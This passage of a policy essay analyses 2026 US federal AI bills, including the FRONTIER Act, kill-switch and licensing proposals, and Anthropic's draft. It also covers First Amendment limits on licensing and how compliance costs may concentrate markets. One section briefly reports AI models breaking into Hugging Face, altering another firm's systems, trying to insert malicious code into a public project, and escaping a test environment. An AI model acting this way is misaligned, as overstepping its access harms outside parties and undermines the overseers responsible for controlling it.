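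The pair introduced a shorter bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), on 23 July. Like SB 53, it has a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It also copies much of SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The bill sorts developers into three tiers.

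- Everyone above the computing threshold must publish a report on each new or substantially modified model and report serious incidents.
- Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a framework and pay for an annual audit.
- Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must retain a licensed verifier, who judges whether their precautions are good enough.

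The bill licenses verifiers, but developers need no licence to train or publish a model. It gives "releasing a model weight" as an example of a change that may count as a substantial modification, so a company that released the weights of a formerly closed model might have to publish a new report. The company can publish the report at the same time as the model.

A new official in the Commerce Department would write the minimum requirements for frameworks and review them every year. The official could raise the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending but could not lower them. Ball's worry therefore applies only to the requirements, which the official could make stricter for large companies without a vote in Congress. Extending the rules to smaller companies would take an act of Congress.

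The largest change from the June draft was an emergency power, which the LessWrong post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* calls "a big stick". The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only on new findings. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violator could go to prison for ten years.

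Such an order would apply to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. Someone unconnected to the developer who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them. Courts would have to decide whether a hosting site that keeps the files available is acting "in concert" with the developer.

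An emergency order would therefore work best before anyone published the weights, but a smaller developer does not have to report on a model until the day of release. If one released a dangerous open model without earlier notice, the next bill might well require developers to give advance notice or get approval.

The bill would also limit the government by making this section the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. No statute set such a limit when the Commerce Department switched off Fable 5, and the clause looks like a response to that episode. It would not stop an order based on another ground, such as rivalry with China.

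### Stricter and milder rivals

The AI Kill Switch Act, from Reps. Ted Lieu (D-California) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas), appeared on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. It would cover systems developed with more than $100 million of computing by companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. The companies would have to be able to cut off users and shut the model down. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so, with a penalty of up to $20 million a day for refusing (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026)). If "shut down" includes copies on other people's computers, no covered company could publish the weights of its best models. SB 1047 avoided this by limiting its shutdown requirement to copies the developer controls.

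In September three senators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, were negotiating a bill that would require developers to design against catastrophic risks and let the government block unsafe models, subject to a challenge in court. They had not published the text (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

*Politico* published Anthropic's own draft bill on 16 October. It would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people (CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026)). Headlines focused on these thresholds, which are the same as those in the FRONTIER Act. The main difference is that a federal court would decide whether to block a model under Anthropic's draft. The Commerce Department would have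 to persuade the court, which would give no special weight to the department's judgement and would have to consider the harm that a block would do to the developer and its users. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that evaluators could certify themselves and that the department could never set standards for them.

An Anthropic spokesperson defended the contents of the company's leaked draft bill as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on" (TechSpot, *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, 2026). But within days the company promised to revise the draft (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). Its head of federal affairs conceded that the language overriding state laws was not precise enough.

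The SAFE AI Act, from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, would let states go further than the federal rules. The three released an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft on 2 December, which they described as the boldest legislation of its kind so far (Targeted News Service).

The Ban Superintelligence Act is designed to centralize control of AI broadly. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would issue permits for work on "advanced" AI, decide what counts as advanced, and change the definition as technology improved. An open model would need a permit long before anyone could publish it. Laboratories would have to give the department access to their systems and buildings, and the worst offenders could go to prison for 20 years. The sponsors are Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Bernie Sanders. Wilkins (2026), in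 *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, doubts whether moderate Democrats will support the bill.

| Text | Threshold | Main duty | Power to block a model | Open weights | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order, 2023 | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Report training, tests and security | None | Same reports, plus a study | Revoked in 2025 |
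| EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> for systemic risk | Test, reduce risks, report incidents | Commission can order withdrawal | Lighter duties unless risk is systemic | In force |
| SB 1047 | 10<sup>26</sup> and $100 million | Safety plan, audits, reasonable care | Ban on releases with unreasonable risk | Developer responsible for most modified versions | Vetoed in 2024 |
| SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup>, more duties above $500 million revenue | Publish framework, report incidents | None | Covered like other releases | In force |
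| RAISE Act | Close to SB 53 | Close to SB 53 | None after the rewrite | Covered like other releases | Begins January 2027 |
| Executive Order 14409 | Classified hacking tests | None: early access is voluntary | None, and no licensing | No exception in the text | In force |
| FRONTIER Act | 10<sup>26</sup>, more duties for bigger firms | Reports, audits, licensed verifiers | Commerce Secretary, for imminent catastrophe | Covered, orders extend to modified versions | In committee |
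| AI Kill Switch Act | $100 million of computing, $500 million revenue | Be able to shut the model down | Homeland Security | Perhaps impossible to comply | Introduced |
| Anthropic's draft | Frontier developers | Outside evaluation | A court, at Commerce's request | No special rule reported | Under revision |
| SAFE AI Act | Frontier models | Frameworks, outside checks, incident reports | Emergency power | Disputed | Discussion draft |
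| Ban Superintelligence Act | Set by the department | Get a permit, give full access | Department can refuse a permit | Need a permit before training | Introduced |

### Do safety reviews need a ban?

MacCarthy was writing about the voluntary federal programme when he argued that reviews need to be backed by a ban on the models that fail them. The programme apparently leaves out open-weight models. He called it voluntary in name only, because any company that stays out has to worry about export controls.

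A review can have some force without a ban. Under SB 53, a company pays a penalty if it breaks its own published framework, whatever it decides to release. Under the FRONTIER Act, audit reports would be public, and a developer that broke the verification rules could pay up to $1 million a day. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would refer the model to the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* does not list a favourable assessment as a condition of release.

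MacCarthy is right that sponsors who start with reviews tend to want some power to stop a model. All the congressional proposals since July include such a power, as does Anthropic's draft, and most would limit it to emergencies. MacCarthy would go further and make compliance with safety rules a condition of selling any model in the United States, including foreign and open ones, which amounts to licensing. People who support reviews but not licensing can reasonably point to the FRONTIER Act, which separates the two. Their argument is weaker for open models, because an emergency order may come after the weights have spread.

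### Permission to publish

Critics of the SAFE AI Act say the draft would make developers ask permission before publishing a model and hold them liable for versions that other people modify. The sponsors' outline, the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), describes a narrower bill with safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties, and a "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger. It promises due process and mentions neither a general permit nor liability for modified versions.

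That doesn't refute the critics, because press releases seldom highlight a bill's most contested clauses. Maloy's own explanation comes close to the first complaint, since she wants companies to be able to show they have done their homework before a powerful system "go[es] into wide use". Companies would need permission if an official or a verifier had to accept their evidence first, but not if they only had to publish it.

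The second complaint depends on who counts as the developer of a modified model. SB 1047 left the original developer responsible unless the modifier had spent $10 million. The model statute that Ball wrote instead treats anyone who fine-tunes a model as the developer of the new version. That protects people who publish weights, but a hobbyist who retrains a large model could face duties written for its maker. The FRONTIER Act probably spares hobbyists because it defines a frontier developer by the computing used in training. However, it also counts the original training run when someone modifies a model. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking comments, and open-model developers have a strong reason to ask for clearer wording on this point.

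A law that did require permission to publish would raise First Amendment questions. Courts are especially suspicious of "prior restraint", in which the government stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that licensing could probably survive. It argues that the Constitution likely protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. The appeals court panel in Bernstein's encryption case protected source code because programmers read it, but declined to extend that reasoning to code that only machines read, which weights seem to resemble more closely.

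The question is still open. That court withdrew the opinion, and some researchers do study weights to learn how models work, much as cryptographers studied Bernstein's program. Mark and Scher also want approval rules to succeed, and Scher helped write the draft treaty that would ban large training runs.

Even if weights are speech, a licensing scheme can be lawful if it has the right procedures. In a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly and carry the burden of proof, with prompt review by a judge. The FRONTIER Act meets part of this test because it sets deadlines and makes the Secretary justify an order at a hearing. However, no court could review a first order for up to 45 days, except to decide whether the power itself is constitutional. The Ban Superintelligence Act would let an official decide what needs a permit, the kind of discretion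 that troubled the judges in Bernstein. But its permits cover training, which is harder to call speech. Anthropic's draft is the safest of these texts from a court challenge because a judge would decide first, though this is one of the features its critics liked least.

Mark and Scher think administrative law is a bigger problem for licensing. Agencies would need clear authority from Congress, and their usual rulemaking procedures may be too slow for AI. They are more doubtful about classifying AI research as secret, which courts would presume unconstitutional unless publication threatened direct, immediate and irreparable harm.

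### Earlier rules or new events?

SB 1047, SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act reused the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations from Biden's order, and Congress took its definition of catastrophe largely from California. State laws also gave companies and some legislators a reason to want a single national law. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning outside audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risks. Its summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois law as targets.

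The summer's incidents, rather than the earlier rules, explain why proposals to block models multiplied in the summer of 2026. The first was the OpenAI models' break-in at Hugging Face in July. Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, cited it on the day she and her colleagues introduced the bill, and Lieu cited it in support of his own bill. In August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had altered another company's systems during a security test. The British government's AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups cited the incidents and whistleblowers' accounts in a letter that asked the Senate for binding standards and compulsory independent audits but didn't mention open-weight models.

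The FRONTIER Act's emergency section runs to about 16 pages and the text is dated 22 July, so its sponsors had probably drafted most of it before the break-in. Mythos and the June export order are more likely causes of that section, and the break-in helped with publicity. Well before any of this, in December 2024, five senators led by the Republican Mitt Romney proposed a special review office in the Commerce Department (U.S. Senate's *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office* (2024)).

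The four models that reached outside systems or tried to were all closed, and their developers or official testers were running them. MacCarthy mentions one open model that misbehaved, Moonshot's Kimi K3, which escaped its test environment but did not break into anyone else's system. Nobody had used a downloaded model to get around SB 53 or any other narrow rule. The shift in Congress is therefore a response to new dangers and does not support the enforcement need slope. It could still hurt open models, because legislators with closed models in mind may write duties, like the kill switch, that only closed models can meet.

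Rules that require companies to disclose incidents could also lead to broader laws less directly, by giving legislators more incidents to react to. The September letter credits voluntary agreements with making AI development more visible but argues that visibility is not enough. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, called it "only the first step". Opponents of the bill can quote this against it, although he wanted further steps because of the harm the models could do.

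None of the congressional proposals is close to becoming law. The FRONTIER Act has been in committee since the day its sponsors introduced it, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and it will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Democrats will control the next Congress and could begin with a stricter bill, but they would need Trump's signature or two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto. In the order he signed in June, Trump was careful not to authorize compulsory licensing of the kind that the strictest of these bills would create.

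## Whether licensing and compliance costs concentrate a market

Even if Congress avoids licensing, its rules could leave the AI market with fewer competitors, because small developers may not be able to afford to comply. A licence creates a monopoly only if rivals then leave the market or never enter it. China's filing system, for example, works much like a licence and has let hundreds of services through.

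### The same bill for a small firm and a large one

Many compliance costs are roughly fixed. A developer needs somebody to read the law, write a safety plan and deal with auditors, however many customers it has. Suppose this work costs $2 million a year. A developer with $10 million in revenue would spend 20 per cent of it on compliance, while one with $10 billion would spend 0.02 per cent. If the small firm would otherwise have had a 15 per cent profit margin, it would now make a loss. A cost proportional to revenue would not put the small firm at a disadvantage.

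Each new law adds to the fixed cost of compliance. In 2025, US state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). Most of these laws won't apply to any given developer, but each developer has to find out which ones do.

Accounting rules have had this effect. After the Enron and WorldCom scandals, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires publicly traded companies to assess their own financial controls and have an outside auditor check the assessment. According to early Government Accountability Office figures reported by Fox News, companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, compared with 13 cents for companies worth more than $1 billion. The RAND Corporation found that the costs had led more small companies to return to private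 ownership. Those companies avoided the rule while staying in business, and an AI developer could similarly avoid a rule by training slightly smaller models.

### How an exemption for small developers can fail

Lawmakers usually try to protect small firms by applying a rule only above some threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts who advised Governor Newsom, points out that a threshold based on training cost would limit a rule to expensive models, which helps if lawmakers are worried about barriers to competition.

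The Sarbanes-Oxley exemptions have grown because small companies complained about the cost of the rule and Congress listened. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted companies with less than $75 million in publicly held shares from the outside check. Two years later it exempted many newly listed companies for up to five years, and in 2020 regulators exempted more companies with low revenue. The exemptions may have weakened companies' financial controls. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) examined 100 companies that had to correct their accounts. Of the exempt ones, 73 per cent reported both ineffective controls and serious weaknesses, compared with 59 per cent of the others. The sample was too small to support firm conclusions about companies in general.

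A threshold also creates a jump in costs for firms that cross it. In GAO's sample, audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 per cent, in the year a company lost its exemption, and then levelled off. Few companies would stop growing to avoid that increase, but an AI developer might well stay below a threshold that brought a long review or open-ended liability.

Computing thresholds for AI go out of date as training becomes more efficient, and lowering them brings in the smaller developers they were meant to exempt. Thresholds based on user numbers can fail too. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues point out in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024) that hardly anyone had heard of OpenAI before it released ChatGPT.

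The number of AI models above a fixed threshold also grows quickly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites an Epoch AI count showing that, by early 2025, 30 models had been trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Six of them had come out in the previous two months. US regulators adjust one of the Sarbanes-Oxley thresholds for inflation every five years, but AI thresholds would need updating much more often.

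Customers may favor large suppliers even when a well-chosen exemption spares smaller ones from the law. For example, a bank that has to answer for the AI it uses may prefer a supplier with a large legal department.

### What websites did after Europe's privacy law

The best evidence that customers behave this way comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect on 25 May 2018. Websites use outside vendors to sell advertising, host content and count visitors, and these vendors usually handle personal data. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) recorded the vendors on more than 27,000 leading websites throughout 2018, visiting each site as if from France.

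Within a week of the deadline, the average site had cut its vendors from about 14.5 to 12.5, or roughly 15 per cent, and sites were more likely to keep large vendors. Johnson and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares. Ten firms with 10 per cent each would score 10 × 10<sup>2</sup> = 1,000, and a monopoly scores 100<sup>2</sup> = 10,000. The index rose from 146 to 171 for all vendors, or about 17 per cent, and by 25 per cent for advertising vendors. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a rival, and then dropped one of them, kept Google 98.9 per cent of the time. Google and Facebook accounted for the whole increase in concentration, since concentration among the other vendors fell slightly.

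Concentration rose by similar amounts on sites with and without the tools that ask visitors for consent, so visitors' choices don't seem to explain the increase. The websites themselves chose the large vendors, perhaps because those vendors had better products or seemed legally safer.

The overall increase in concentration had disappeared by the end of 2018, though advertising was still 6.3 per cent more concentrated than before. Websites may have learned that smaller vendors were safe to use. Or they may have noticed that nobody was enforcing the law, since regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020. If weak enforcement was the reason, stricter enforcement might have made the increase last. Johnson and colleagues had no clean comparison group, and websites had been adding vendors every year before the law, so the figures for the first week are more reliable than those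 for the end of the year.

The overall market's index of 171 was still well below 2,500, the level that American guidelines of the time called highly concentrated, although some services, such as counting visitors, were already above that level.

### Medical devices and prior approval

The GDPR is weak evidence about licensing because it didn't require permission to do business. Medical devices are a better test, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires approval for some types and has eased the requirement for others. Devices in the strictest class generally need clinical evidence, at an average cost of $75 million. Those in the middle class generally have to be shown to be equivalent to an existing device, which costs $24 million on average and takes about ten months. Makers of the lowest-risk devices usually just register.

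Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, compared device types that the FDA moved to a less strictly regulated class with similar types that it did not reclassify. When a type moved from the strictest class to the middle one, entry by firms that had never submitted a device rose by 600 per cent, and entry by established firms rose fivefold. When a type moved from the middle class to the lowest, entry by new firms rose by 72 per cent and entry by established firms did not change. The largest gains in innovation came from small firms with little experience of the FDA, as one would expect if the approval process had been keeping them out.

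The underlying numbers are less dramatic than the percentages. In *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, a discussion of an earlier version of the study, Fiedler notes that the move out of the strictest class added about 2.3 new devices a year to a starting rate of 0.5, and that only about 30 per cent of the additional devices came from new firms. New firms therefore added about 0.7 devices a year for each type. The prices of procedures that used these devices hardly changed. Easing approval helped newcomers, but established companies made most of the additional devices.

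Some economists argue that approval can help newcomers, because customers who trust the regulator will buy from a firm they don't know. That could matter in AI, where a hospital has few ways to judge a start-up's model.

Serious injuries did not rise significantly after either change, and fell after devices moved to the lowest class. Rogers thinks liability explains this. Firms that no longer needed approval also lost a legal defence based on having followed the FDA's rules, so they faced more risk from lawsuits. The improvement was concentrated among larger firms, since a small firm can go bankrupt instead of paying victims. Anyone who prefers liability to AI licensing therefore has to explain who would pay if a small developer's model caused a catastrophe.

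These devices were also established types whose faults doctors already knew. Rogers warns that easing the rules while people are still discovering how a product fails can increase the danger. Experts are still discovering how the most capable AI models fail, so the safety results don't apply to them. The results on entry probably do, because an expensive approval process should discourage small firms whatever the product.

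### What each kind of rule asks of an agency

Guha and colleagues examine whether a government agency could carry out four common proposals for AI. The table gives their main concerns.

| Tool | What the agency has to do | Risk for smaller developers |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Know what to ask for, and check the answers | The work may fall disproportionately on some firms |
| Registration | Choose criteria that track risk, handle many entries, catch evaders | Heavy requirements favour large organizations |
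| Licensing | Set standards in advance, review applications, monitor and revoke licences | High costs and delays can keep firms out |
| Auditing | Agree on uniform tests, keep auditors independent | Audits work but are expensive |

The differences are less clear in practice. American pesticide makers have to register their products, but the government weighs costs and benefits before accepting a product, so registration is really a form of licensing.

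Licensing puts the greatest burden on an agency. A general AI model has no single use to test, whereas a car's crash test can imitate a real crash. Companies also update their models often, and the agency would have to decide which updates need a new licence. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a summary of the article, estimates that setting up the agency and its standards would take months or years. The FDA had approved 950 medical devices that use AI by August 2024, so an agency can license AI products in large numbers, although most of those devices have a narrow purpose.

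Licensing delays may hurt small developers more than fees do. In 2018, the FDA's median review time for a standard drug was 10.1 months. Drugs sell for many years, but an AI model that waited that long could be nearly out of date on release. A large company could sell its previous model in the meantime, while a start-up might have nothing else to sell. Guha and colleagues warn that licensing with requirements this heavy could be a "(partial) ban in practice".

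An agency can also concentrate a market by choosing who gets access, as the Commerce Department did with its "trusted partners" in June 2026. In that case a firm's connections may matter more than its size.

### What AI rules cost, and what chips cost

Critics of AI regulation often cite an estimate that complying with the EU's AI Act could add up to 17 per cent to the cost of developing a system. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites it, along with an estimate of up to €400,000 for some systems, and *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites it too. Both papers take the 17 per cent figure from the same 2021 study, which came out three years before the EU adopted the Act. The figure doesn't include the cost of the duties that now apply to the most capable models.

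Complying with those laws would probably cost their targets little compared with their other spending. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, the annual audit would apply only to developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. If compliance cost a developer at that threshold $2 million a year, it would add about 0.6 per cent to its AI spending. The cost would have to be many times higher to drive such a company out of the market.

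The costs of chips and training have concentrated frontier AI development even without regulation. Epoch AI found that AI companies spend most of their money on computing, a result cited in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites Epoch's estimates that OpenAI spent $50,000 on the training run for GPT-2, $2.1 million for GPT-3 and $41 million for GPT-4. In 2024 Amodei predicted that the next models would cost about $1 billion each, and the generation after that about $10 billion. Very few companies can raise that much money, whether or not they need a licence.

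Small developers can still compete behind the frontier. In late 2025 Arcee AI, a Silicon Valley start-up, spent much of its remaining cash training a single open-weight model, which took 33 days. It succeeded with far less funding than the largest laboratories, according to OODA Loop's *The Race to Build an American Alternative to Cheap AI From China*. A company in that position might not survive an extra $2 million a year or a ten-month wait. Compliance costs therefore threaten developers who publish open models more than companies at the frontier, and a rule that covered firms like Arcee could do harm that an audit of OpenAI would not. Such a rule could also start Volokh's political power slope by leaving fewer companies to oppose the next one.

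### Trading antitrust relief for open releases

Safety measures can concentrate a market without imposing any costs on small firms, by letting the leaders cooperate. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and Just Security reported in August 2026 that lawyers at AI companies hesitate to let researchers contact their counterparts elsewhere about security threats. Start-ups with less money for legal advice may hesitate even more. In July, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks had introduced a bill to give such cooperation a safe harbour from antitrust liability (林 (2026), in *抗衡中國開源AI影響力 美國擬推「安全港」促模型穩定釋出*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse".

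The suspicion is reasonable. The laboratories want to cooperate against distillation, among other things, and distillation is one way cheaper rivals catch up with them. Companies that meet to discuss security could also discuss prices or release dates.

*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, published in October 2026 by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes that laboratories using the safe harbour should in return have to publish capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation. American companies now publish open models when it suits them, so developers can't plan around the next release and often choose Chinese models. According to 林, Chinese models had 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5 per cent for American ones.

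The releases would let any company with servers offer the models, and competition between those companies would push prices towards the cost of computing. Plan A similarly tries to limit concentration by making companies publish their research. The Manhattan Institute's version is much easier to adopt, because it doesn't restrict anyone's right to publish a model and binds only the companies that ask for relief.

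A steady supply of free models from OpenAI or Google wouldn't necessarily help small developers, and it could take customers away from a company like Arcee. More open models would also make misuse harder to police. Curl and Rozenshtein expect this conflict whenever a policy spreads AI more widely.

The hardest question is what happens when a model fails its evaluation. If the laboratory kept its antitrust relief, it would have little reason to make its models safe enough to publish. If it lost the relief, it would have a strong reason to press the evaluators for a pass, and nobody could recall the weights if the evaluators wrongly passed the model. *Position* (2025), a paper on the same problem, instead proposes requiring the leading laboratories to publish small versions of their models. Small versions are less likely to be dangerous, but they would also put less pressure on the prices of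 the large ones.
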